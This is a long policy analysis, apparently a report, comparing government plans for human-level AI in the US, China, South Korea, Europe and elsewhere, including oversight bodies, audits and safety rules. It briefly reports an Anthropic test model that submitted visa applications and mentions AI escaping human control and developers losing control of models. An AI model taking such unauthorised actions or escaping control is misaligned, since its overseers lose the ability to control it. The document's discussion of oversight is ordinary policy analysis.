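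The White House statement, as quoted in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), says that the companies will announce "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls" by the end of the year. These controls would monitor the alignment of models in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. They are useful and have firm dates, but the companies will write the roadmap, and it is a plan for supervising models better rather than for building human-level AI.

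### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to coordinate all this, on 4 October. Its task, in his words, is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reports. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and the defence and Treasury secretaries are members, and Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside.

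The White House released few details, so most of what is known about the charter comes from press reports, which Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* summarises. The Force is to study risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, and to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. Its report to the president should also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The reported subjects do not include human-level AI.

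The Force's 120 days end on 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement, or on 12 February if counted from 15 October, when the Force formally adopted its charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) uses the 15 October start.

At that first meeting, the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers, under Sacks. It will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Clayton told CNBC that Michael would lead a committee on incident reports, Kupor one on critical infrastructure and Ferguson one on law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

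The Force's leaders nevertheless warned companies that week that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents. An Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications prompted the warning. But the Force has no legal powers of its own, and Clayton said enforcement would fall to the FTC or the Justice Department. Both can act only if a company has broken an existing law. The FTC can act against firms that deceive consumers, so a company that publicly promised an audit and skipped it might be taking a legal risk. It is much less clear which law a company would break by building a model it could not control.

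### The five questions

| | Defined target | Dated steps | Money | Who is responsible | Rule for arrival or danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2024 | AGI, defined | None | Requested, never granted | Not settled | None |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | "Dominance", undefined | Few | Existing budgets | Many departments | Tests of models only |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | A platform for science | Yes, up to 270 days | Existing budgets | Energy secretary | None |
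| Pentagon committee, 2025 law | AGI, undefined | Report by 31 January 2027 | None of its own | Deputy secretary of defence | To be written, for the Pentagon |
| Order on frontier models, June 2026 | A hacking threshold | Yes, 30 and 60 days | Existing budgets | NSA director, for the threshold | Voluntary early access |
| Company accord, September 2026 | None | 31 December and 31 January | The companies' own | The companies | Audits, without penalties |
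| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | To "lead the World" | Report in 120 days | None announced | Clayton | May recommend one |

Several of these documents set dates and assign responsible officials for other goals, such as a science platform, a set of tests, and two reports. No American plan in force sets a date for human-level AI, funds its development, or makes anyone responsible for achieving it. The commission's proposal is the only one of these documents that both aims at AGI and defines it.

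The most important gap is in the last column. If a company finished a model next month that could do all the work of its own researchers, it could ask the NSA whether the model counted as covered and let officials try it for 30 days. Its auditor might check whether the model hacked into computer systems. But nobody would have a duty to decide whether the company may use the model to develop its successor, which could begin an intelligence explosion. The president could improvise with export controls, purchasing decisions or emergency laws, but he would be doing so in a hurry, with China not far behind.

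### Whether a missing roadmap is a mistake

The administration's defenders would say it is right to clear obstacles and let companies work out the technical route. "The U.S. tech sector is ahead. It's going to stay ahead," Stanley said in September. The companies have far more money for this than the government has set aside, and officials have no special knowledge of which route will work. Governments have guessed wrong before. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year national programme to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason by formal logic. It trained many good researchers, but the industry went in another direction, and later AI was based mostly on neural networks.

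This is a good reason for the government not to prescribe a technical route, and probably a good reason not to announce a date. It doesn't explain why the government hasn't defined human-level AI or set a rule for what to do when it arrives. Companies can decide how to build a model, but they can't decide for the country who may command a technology that might disarm other states, or what happens if a developer loses control of it.

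Clayton expects ways of governing AI to develop through dialogue, and points to how the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired, and the Federal Reserve handle risk. The comparison is odd because the Super Intelligence Force cannot inspect AI companies or order them to change. Bank supervisors can do both to banks, which is partly why dialogue with them works.

Democratic critics think the administration has slogans instead of a plan. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Trahan is right about durability. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety less than fifteen months after it was issued, and a future president could revoke all three of Trump's. The criticism about slogans is less fair to the June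 order and the December deadlines, which assign specific tasks to named people. A fairer criticism is that these tasks concern hacking and supervision, while the administration's stated goal is to win a race, and nobody in the administration has defined where that race ends.

Others fear a real state programme more than the lack of one. Hendrycks and colleagues fear it would provoke China, while Katzke and Futerman fear it would make a coup easier. A more ordinary worry comes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If the government owned the project, no outside supplier could refuse what Anthropic refused.

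These are strong objections to a government laboratory, but they are weaker against the commission's proposal, under which companies would still have done the work. They hardly apply to a rule for what happens when human-level AI arrives. The federal government certifies airliners, grounds unsafe ones and investigates crashes without building the planes itself. It could likewise leave AI development to companies, require them to report when a model can replace their own researchers, and give one office the power to halt the next step in development.

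On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. Trump has called opposition to AI a "SICK conspiracy" and argues that limits would help China, so he is very unlikely to sign it.

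## What plans the Chinese government has

Trump's argument that limits would help China is strongest if the Chinese government is also trying to reach human-level AI. China's plans are easier to check than the American ones because many contain dates and percentages, but the percentages measure how widely people use AI. The plans rarely mention human-level AI, and the Chinese term they use for it can also mean something much more ordinary.

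### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan called for China to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a target size for the core AI industry at each date, rising to 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) by 2030. An office in the science ministry was in charge of the plan, and most of the money had to come from existing programmes, local governments and companies.

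That target is firmer than the White House's promise of dominance, because statisticians can check whether the industry is worth 1 trillion yuan. But China could hit it with good face recognition and factory software, without building general AI. The plan does list "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among its research topics. In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), Kyle Chan counts this as one passing mention. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, reads the same words as the beginning of a national goal. It also cites a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of AI, though it acknowledges that he did not refer to general AI by name.

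### Beijing's institute and its imitators

Officials in the capital were more explicit. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with support from the city and the national science and education ministries. Its founder, Song-Chun Zhu, had just returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. According to the institute's 2026 brochure, he started special classes in general AI at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021, and BIGAI and Peking University set up a state key laboratory for general AI in 2023. In 2024 his team presented "Tong Tong", an AI agent in the form of a little girl, as the world's first general intelligent agent. The city government mentioned the agent in its annual work report.

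BIGAI is the clearest example of Chinese officials funding work on human-level AI in roughly the Western sense. Jamestown describes its task as building agents with core human cognitive abilities. But BIGAI is a research institute with its own theory of how to do that, and China's leading models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

In May 2023 the city published measures to promote general AI. Officials promised to pool computing power from several cloud providers, open up data for training models, fund research on algorithms and develop tests for general AI. They also wanted researchers to explore "new paths" to it through robots and systems modelled on the brain. Jamestown calls this the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. Chan replies that the measures hardly differ from any other Chinese policy on AI, with the same support for chips, data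 and applications. He adds that officials seem to use "AI" and "general AI" almost interchangeably.

The other local programmes mostly support Chan's view. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and held a national competition that drew more than 300 teams, with subsidies for some winners that set up in the province. Inner Mongolia held a similar contest for over 120 companies. Both were for applications of general AI, so the organisers presumably thought that general AI already existed.

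Shanghai is a better example for Jamestown's argument. In April 2025, its officials divided the subject into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence, which at least looks like a research agenda. "Embodied" AI has a physical body, such as a robot or a self-driving car.

### AI Plus and its percentages

The national government's main AI policy since August 2025 has been "AI Plus", a drive to put the technology to use in six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council's text sets three dates:

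- By 2027, new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications should have an adoption rate above 70 per cent.
- By 2030, the rate should be above 90 per cent.
- By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

The sentence that sets the 70 per cent target omits what the percentage measures. It could be a share of people, companies or devices, and how hard the target is to reach depends on which. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, calls the numbers aspirational and explains that officials and companies use such figures to decide where to put their efforts. She would rather judge the policy by output per worker in each industry than by how many robots China installs.

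Chan notes that AI Plus does not refer directly to AGI, and compares it to "Internet Plus", a 2015 campaign to get Chinese industry and public services online. But Jamestown argues that by promoting agents and large models, the State Council in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark. This is a very loose use of the term, because China could have an AI agent on nearly every phone by 2030 without any system that matches people at most mental work. A Chinese laboratory could also build such a system and keep it to itself, which would not change the adoption rate.

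### Twelve characters in the Five-Year Plan

China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026. The plan covers all economic and social policy until 2030 and influences budgets and officials' careers at every level of government. AI is much more prominent than in the previous plan. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of China specialists, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six. The newsletter AI Safety in China counts 30 in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), perhaps because it treats compound terms differently.

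The plan mentions general AI once, in chapter 12, at the end of a sentence about encouraging new kinds of AI such as agents and robots. The phrase is "exploring pathways towards general AI" in EUCLERA's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, and makes up less than one ten-thousandth of the text. The translation also adds "actively" before "exploring", but the Chinese sentence, which *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* reproduces, has no such word.

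By comparison, a box on AI Plus runs for three pages and covers smartphones, AI companions and health assistants. The planners promise only feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which is a cautious commitment if the government is racing to build human-level AI. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, points out in the DigiChina forum that the premier's work report, which sets priorities for the coming year, does not mention AGI. She concludes that officials consider it worth researching but not urgent.

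Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese business magazine, calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Chorzempa reads it differently, quoting its military metaphors about storming "heavily fortified positions" and winning the strategic initiative. Both descriptions fit parts of the plan, which is ambitious about spreading AI and making chips without foreign help but contains little about where the technology might end up. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the plan also prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI and autonomous systems in the armed forces. That bears on whether there is an arms race, but autonomous drones don't require human-level AI.

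The largest sums are for goals other than human-level AI. Chan told Congress in April that China has a "Manhattan Project-like program" for chips, and Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report of up to 500 billion yuan (about $70 billion) in extra subsidies for the chip industry. Chan also says embodied AI is one of the main targets of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. Some of this money would help anyone trying to build human-level AI, but Chinese planners have published no budget for that purpose.

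### What happens if something goes wrong

The Five-Year Plan covers safety in more detail than its predecessor. It provides for managing risks throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. AI Safety in China notes that this wording closely follows remarks Xi made in 2025. The only harms the plan names are data misuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, though several chapters address unemployment separately.

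Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, highlights the plan's "trigger-based regulation" for new industries in the DigiChina forum. Regulators let companies go ahead, then intervene quickly once a specific danger appears. This has worked tolerably for consumer products, because regulators still have time to write a rule after a deepfake fools some people. It is poorly suited to an AI that its developer can't control, since by the time the danger is obvious it may be too late to intervene.

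Some people close to the government want it to do more. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed in the *People's Daily* that several departments jointly run an emergency system for AI, with regular drills. Qi Xiangdong, who chairs a cybersecurity company and sits on a national advisory body, warned that AI could escape human control as its abilities grow. Neither has yet led to a rule on who would make which decisions, and when.

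| | Defined target | Dated steps | Money | Who is responsible | Rule for arrival or danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation plan, 2017 | World's main AI innovation centre | 2020, 2025 and 2030 | Mostly existing programmes | Science ministry | None for human-level AI |
| Beijing's measures, 2023 | "New paths" to general AI, undefined | Part of a 2023–2025 city plan | City support for research | City government | None for human-level AI |
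| AI Plus, 2025 | Adoption rates | 2027, 2030 and 2035 | No overall sum | National planning commission | None for human-level AI |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026 | "Pathways" to general AI, undefined | None for general AI | None set aside for general AI | No single body | Monitoring and emergency response, in general terms |

A commenter on the forum post predicted that more detailed policies would follow within months, because five-year plans affect the promotion of provincial leaders. One followed in July, when Chongqing published its own AI plan for 2026–2030. Its main figures for 2030 are a core AI industry of more than 250 billion yuan and an adoption rate above 90 per cent, the same rate as in AI Plus. If provincial leaders do read the national plan for what will get them promoted, Chongqing's leaders seem to have concluded that adoption matters most.

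### A term with two meanings

The 12 characters are hard to interpret because the term 通用人工智能 is ambiguous. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two, *tongyong*, mean "general" or "for common use". The whole term can therefore mean either AI with the general intelligence of a person or AI that is useful for many purposes.

Officials have explained the term "general AI" at least once. After the Politburo (the Communist Party's top two dozen or so leaders) used it in 2023, the *People's Daily* published an article contrasting it with "specialised" AI, which does one kind of task. Chan takes this as evidence for the ordinary meaning. But the passage he quotes also equates general AI with "strong AI", an old name for machines that think as people do, and describes it as reasoning "in a human-like way". Its example is a system that can combine text, pictures and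 speech and apply what it has learned to a new task. Today's chatbots already do that fairly well, so if this is the official definition, China may have reached general AI without announcing it.

The state's translators have not settled how to translate the term that Costigan prefers to render as "general-purpose AI". Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), an English report by the official news agency, uses "artificial general intelligence".

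In the Chinese originals that Chan quotes, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all use the English letters "AGI" for what they hope to build. This suggests that the Chinese term may not be an exact equivalent, but the evidence is thin because Chinese engineers use English abbreviations all the time.

The ambiguity also makes it unclear whether the Five-Year Plan's phrase is new. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the 2017 plan used the same Chinese term in the phrase "general artificial intelligence mathematical models", so the claim holds only if the term has changed its meaning since then or if that phrase was never about AGI.

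### The case that Beijing is racing

Zilan Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, suggests that anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously should first decide what they mean by AGI and whom they are asking about. She gives the example of an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that mocks the hype by advertising itself as "all about bubbles". Much of the disagreement among specialists comes from answering her questions differently.

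In October 2025, Jamestown made the fullest case that there is a race. It argues that the Party wants both breakthroughs and adoption, and that outsiders who notice only the adoption miss half the strategy. It says adoption makes money and maintains public support, while breakthroughs free China from depending on foreigners and may lead to AGI. Its evidence is a series of official texts from 2017 to 2025, together with BIGAI and the local programmes.

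Jamestown is right that the Party is interested in frontier research, as these plans show, but its case that the Party is pursuing AGI is much weaker. In June 2025, the industry ministry told officials to coordinate "general large models" and industry-specific ones. The ministry was distinguishing broad products from narrow ones, but Jamestown took the order to mean that AGI had entered industrial strategy. Jamestown also cites a remark by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is a certainty as evidence of what the Party-state believes. Still, the term AGI did appear in a Five-Year Plan five months after Jamestown published, which is more than skeptics of its view had led people to expect.

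Analysts interpret the April 2025 Politburo session on AI differently. Xi wanted China to lead in AI and wanted people to use it, but he did not mention AGI. Jamestown highlights his call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", and thinks that, coming just after DeepSeek's success, it amounted to tacit support for AGI. *China's AI Strategy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, emphasizes the state broadcaster's headline, which urged an "application-oriented approach".

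### The case that it isn't

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued the opposite a month before Jamestown, in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025). They report that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's kind of AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to get there. The leadership had not made AGI a national priority, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a huge state investment in it. Instead, they saw a government trying to move the economy away from cheap exports and counting on AI to help.

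Their description of the policies has held up well, but their description of the advisers may be out of date, because it is from September 2025 and AI has improved enormously since. An adviser who doubted then that language models could reach AGI has had plenty of reasons to reconsider. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also want the United States to cooperate with China on safety, which would be easier to defend if China is not racing. Having an interest in the answer doesn't make them wrong, and the same is true of the American companies that have an interest in a race.

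Chan also suggests why Beijing might care less than Washington. Chinese technology leaders seldom predict that AGI is a year or two away, and they rarely describe it as a prize only one country can win. "Nobody 'won' the internet," Chan writes. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, told a meeting in Beijing that once someone has shown that a technical route works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese political economist Di Dongsheng likens the American pursuit of AI to a search for divine enlightenment and prefers China's more practical course.

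Chinese policymakers seem to be betting that an intelligence explosion will not let the leader in AI pull away. A country that expects to catch up quickly does not need a plan to build human-level AI first, and going without one is sensible if the leader stays only a few months ahead. It would be a serious mistake if the leader did pull away.

They might also be hiding their real plans. Chan doubts it, because officials use the term in public and let company leaders talk about AGI as much as they like. He proposed three things to watch in February 2026, and there has been news on each of them:

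- **Chip imports.** Beijing still keeps most of the H200s on offer out of the mainland, which a government in a sprint would not do.
- **Control of computing power.** A government in a sprint might take over the data centres of Alibaba and Tencent. The Five-Year Plan does provide for nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing power, but Kendra Schaefer of Trivium explains in the DigiChina forum that the purpose is to send work to data centres that are standing idle.
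- **Open models.** A government in a sprint would want its best models kept secret. The premier's work report in March promised support for open-source AI. October's draft export rules would restrict some very capable models, but not technology that is already public.

The third has shifted slightly, and a national system for scheduling computing power could one day help the state concentrate it. None of this looks like a sprint so far. Chan held to his view after the Five-Year Plan came out, and told Congress in April that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. But his indicators would be much less likely to reveal a slower effort that might take ten or fifteen years.

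### Adoption as a road to AGI

Some Chinese researchers think that adopting AI will lead to AGI, though both sides tend to treat the two as alternatives. On this view, an AI can't learn to think as people do from text alone, and has to act in the world and see what happens. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), says engineers first build a brain that can use language and understand images, then give it hands and feet. The AI predicts what will happen, tries something, and changes its own model according to the result.

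Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) take seriously the idea that China's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a national strategy. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes how projects in the city expose AI to real-world problems, and argues that this supports China's "march to general AI". A December 2025 CSET report on embodied AI argues that China is pursuing the technology both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI.

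If they are right, the robots and factories that Chan and The Wire China treat as evidence against a race are partly an AGI programme, which would explain why the Five-Year Plan mentions general AI straight after embodied and swarm intelligence. The programme would be slow, because robots have to be built first and can learn only as fast as they can act in the physical world. But the theory may be mistaken. The systems that have come closest to human-level AI so far learned mostly from text and computer code, and officials in an ageing country would have good reasons to want factory robots even if they had no interest in AGI.

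### CNAS's four lenses

CNAS took a position between the two camps in August 2026. It considered four interpretations of China's behaviour and concluded that the truth was probably a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. It judged that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet", and might never be.

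This mixed answer fits the documents better than either of the bolder claims. General AI was a research topic in 2017, a city policy in 2023 and a phrase in the Five-Year Plan in 2026, so government attention to it has grown, but not quickly. However, almost any new evidence can fit a mixed answer. If Beijing announced a large AGI laboratory, or dropped the term altogether, CNAS could say that the mix had changed.

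Despite its verdict, CNAS recommends that American officials prepare for the worst by rehearsing when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends that they build a technically sophisticated way to track the resources going into AGI, which would help settle the question of China's plans with better evidence than competing translations.

### Companies with larger ambitions than their government

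Many Chinese company leaders are pursuing AGI. Yang Zhilin has said he named his company Moonshot because reaching AGI was his moonshot. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, expects to reach AGI by combining text, images and sound. The government has not discouraged them, and the premier invited Yan to a meeting early in 2026. Costigan thinks the companies understand that they may pursue AGI as long as it does not become all that China does with AI.

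The state also has many ways to steer companies without giving orders, some of which Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management lists in the DigiChina forum. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and energy subsidies have reportedly halved the power bills of some data centres that use Chinese chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the Five-Year Plan was final because doing so had become almost a requirement for large public contracts. These incentives push companies towards Chinese hardware and paying customers, but neither reward nor punish work on AGI.

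The plan's tenth chapter could bring the companies' ambitions into state policy. It would let leading companies choose the technical route on national research projects and decide how to distribute the funds, and would admit some of the companies' own major projects to the national programme. If DeepSeek or Alibaba took part on those terms, public money could pay for work on human-level AI even though no official had set it as a goal. Ben Murphy, a translation manager at CSET, warns that this part of the plan states aspirations but gives few specifics, so it may have little effect.

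Strong Chinese models reopened the argument in 2026. An article in The Wire China describes the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 as another "shock" for people who thought Chinese laboratories had fallen far behind or were uninterested in the frontier. It blames analysts who concluded from Beijing's interest in adoption that China was "not AGI-pilled", meaning not convinced that AGI is near and important.

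The complaint is fair when aimed at anyone who treated the Chinese government and Chinese companies as one. The models show that the companies want to be at the frontier and can get close to it with far less money than their American rivals. They are weaker evidence about the government, which has its own reasons to support strong models, including exports and independence from American suppliers. The models are also consistent with what Chan had been pointing out for months, that the companies talk about AGI and the government mostly doesn't.

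Beijing's statements since September have not changed this. Around the two autumn summits, Chinese officials talked about keeping AI under human control and cooperating on its risks. The draft export rules set numerical thresholds for very capable models, which no national AI plan does. But crossing a threshold would affect only whether a company may export the model, and the company could still build a more powerful one at home.

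## What plans other governments have

Outside the United States and China, South Korea has come closest to a dated plan for human-level AI. In February it set a deadline for opening a national institute to work on AGI. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Russia and the United Arab Emirates mostly want to spread AI through their economies and rely less on foreign suppliers. Officials call the second aim "sovereign AI", meaning AI that no foreign government or company can switch off.

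### South Korea's superintelligence institute

In February 2025, a South Korean government paper, *Strengthening National AI Capability by Expanding AI Computing Infrastructure* (2025), proposed a long-term AGI research programme worth about 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million). The Asia Business Daily reported that in April officials chose ten projects to work out how such research should proceed and gave them 3.75 billion won for the year, less than half a per cent of the proposed total.

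South Korea's AI Action Plan for 2026–2028, which followed a year later, contains 326 recommendations, each with a responsible ministry and a deadline. One is to create an institute, provisionally named the "National Superintelligence Institute". The science ministry was to design it by the end of June 2026 and must open it by the end of December. The institute would develop technologies that could overturn the world order in AI, "such as AGI", and help make South Korea one of the top three countries in AI technology by 2030.

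The plan describes AGI as AI that learns and reasons for itself and comes close to human-level general intelligence. The Korean word for "general", like the Chinese one, can also mean "general-purpose", but the drafters added the English letters "AGI", so there is little doubt which they meant. They set no budget for the institute and no test of success. With the deadline weeks away, it is unclear whether the institute will open on time.

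The South Korean drafters justify the institute by pointing to the United States. They describe the Pentagon's research agency and a scheme that shares computing power with American researchers as parts of an "AGI Manhattan Project", and they also cite the Genesis Mission. But Congress never created an AGI Manhattan Project, and Genesis is for science, so South Korea is responding partly to a programme that does not exist.

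Far more money is going to a separate project to build a frontier model. The science ministry wants to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in it, half of the AI budget it has requested for 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry to inject $3.5 bil. to develop frontier AI model* (2026). Of this, 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data, as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Companies that take part must match the state's money. The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*, a Reuters report, gives the next steps:

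- In December 2026, parliament votes on the budget.
- The ministry then holds a competition and could choose a lead developer as early as February 2027.
- Work begins in March 2027.

Officials have already lowered their goal slightly. In September they wanted a model on a par with the world's best, but by October they were aiming to compete with the leading Chinese open models. The project also overlaps with an older one, which originally aimed for about 95 per cent of the leading models' performance. The ministry expects to choose two finalists for the older project in February too. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Lee (2026) describes doubts about how the two projects will divide the work.

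Neither model has to be human-level, but the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, connects the effort to AGI. According to The Asia Business Daily, he told reporters that once someone achieves AGI "the speed gap will grow exponentially", and that South Korea has to compete at the frontier to get there. This is close to the intelligence-explosion argument, and it comes from the minister who is asking for the money. It also undermines his target of catching up with the second-best group, because a country in that group would still fall behind if the gap grew exponentially after AGI.

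Bae's ministry has begun to discuss what happens when AGI arrives. In August it held a meeting on "The Dawn of the Artificial General Intelligence Era", where he called that era inevitable. Money Today's *AI resembling the number one in all fields is coming* (2026) reports talks on jobs for young people, medicine, education and how to share the gains. It doesn't mention who would take charge if a developer lost control. A law in force since January requires developers to manage the risks of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, but this general safety duty includes no procedure for the arrival of AGI.

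South Korea also has its own version of Genesis. The Ministry of Science and ICT's K-Moonshot strategy (2026) aims to double research productivity by 2030, which it measures by the country's share of the world's most cited papers, and to complete twelve national missions by 2035. Good specialised AI might be enough to meet all of these goals.

### Europe's joint laboratory

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. The Commission has not made that a goal, and it prefers the term "frontier AI". According to the Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*, its Frontier AI Initiative, announced in October 2025 and launched that November, is meant to make Europe more competitive and less dependent.

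The initiative's first contest was modest. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) invited European developers to compete for the chance to train one open model of at least 400 billion parameters. China's draft export rules would require a licence at five times that size. The winner gets up to 2.5 per cent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year. If the total shared capacity equals about 50,000 H100s, which is a rough guess, the winner could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 calculations, slightly fewer than the largest known Chinese training run used.

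More than 100 experts advised the European Commission that the next one or two years could be decisive. They gave priority to computing power and energy and called for ambitious targets for 2030, according to the Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026). The Commission has not adopted their advice as its official position. It had already planned to double yearly AI research funding to more than €3 billion, according to The Decoder's *European Commission launches Apply AI and AI in Science strategies*, but that money covers all kinds of AI.

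The most ambitious step came on 2 December 2026, when France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative with the Commission's support. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that the seven states are setting up a consortium to pool public computing power. The consortium will own a non-profit laboratory, which will hire researchers, choose projects and share out the computing time. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

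The French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chip company AMD, have promised €800 million of that over five years, some of it as computing time and engineering help. Amazon plans to invest about as much as the first phase's total value every two days.

The computing power is more impressive than the money. The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. If the chips were as fast as H100s and all worked on one model, they could perform about 1.4 × 10^26 calculations in a year, several times as many as the largest known Chinese run. Using them all on one model is unlikely, because the laboratory will divide the hours among many projects, and the launch documents do not say which machines will supply the hours or whether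 enough of them can work together.

The research agenda covers models that predict how the physical world will respond to an action, new training methods, simulation and tools for science. Some of this could lead towards human-level AI, and several Chinese researchers think learning from the physical world is the way to reach it. But the founders have not made human-level AI a target. They want both open science and new companies, and have not yet decided who may use the results.

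Europe is further ahead on rules. Under the EU's AI Act, developers whose models take more than 10^25 calculations to train must normally assess and reduce serious risks, which include loss of human control under the accompanying code of practice. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules and order a dangerous model off the European market. No American or Chinese plan gives an official such clear power over frontier models. But this power depends on the European market, so it might do little to restrain a company in California that kept its best model to itself and used it to build the next one.

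### Five governments with other priorities

Japan's cabinet approved its second national AI plan in July 2026, seven months after the first. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) assigns each measure to a ministry, under a central AI headquarters. Its strategy chapters do not mention human-level AI. They say that "AI creating AI" has become possible, but conclude from this that Japan must get better at using AI in factories, offices and robots. The plan cites a government projection that faster adoption would add 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth. *Japan Eyes 1-T.-Yen Aid for Domestic AI Development* (Jiji Press, 2025) reported that, in December 2025, the government was also planning about 1 trillion yen ($6 billion) in aid for domestic AI development over five years. The expected applicant was a new company backed by SoftBank and others.

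The British government adopted its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, promising to expand public computing for AI research twentyfold by 2030 and to create a Sovereign AI Unit, which later received up to £500 million. The science and technology department is in charge of the plan, which does not set AGI as a target. The government's 2021 strategy had already mentioned the long-term risk of AGI that does not share human aims. Its AI Security Institute now tests leading models for dangerous abilities but cannot block their release. Google DeepMind, which aims to build AGI, is based in London but has an American owner.

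India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. The electronics and IT ministry uses the money to rent out chips at subsidised prices, support start-ups, train workers and pay for models that handle Indian languages well. The mission has no target for human-level AI.

Russia's AI strategy up to 2030, which President Putin approved in 2019 and revised in 2024, discusses "strong" AI that can handle varied tasks and adapt to new conditions, but as a subject for long-term research. The firm targets are for things like the number of AI graduates and how much organisations spend on the technology, and the cabinet reports to the president on progress. Although Putin has said the leader in AI would rule the world, the strategy's target for computing power is modest. It aims for one exaflop by 2030, which is only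 about 1,000 H100 chips if Russia measures it as AI developers do.

The United Arab Emirates wants to be a world leader in AI by 2031 and has had an AI minister since 2017. Its national strategy is about using AI in government and industry. Its main strengths are money and electricity. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, is building a data centre campus planned for five gigawatts. The first gigawatt would serve OpenAI and its partners and could power close to a million H100s. The chips need American export licences, so the US government decides how fast the campus can grow.

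### Buying access or building a national model

A country that can't match American or Chinese computing power can still buy access to the models built with it. This is cheap and provides the best models available. If Ding is right that nations gain most by using a technology widely, it may also provide most of the benefit. South Koreans are already using American models without waiting for their government. About half the population used generative AI in February, and nearly 23 million people used ChatGPT, according to The Express Tribune's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026).

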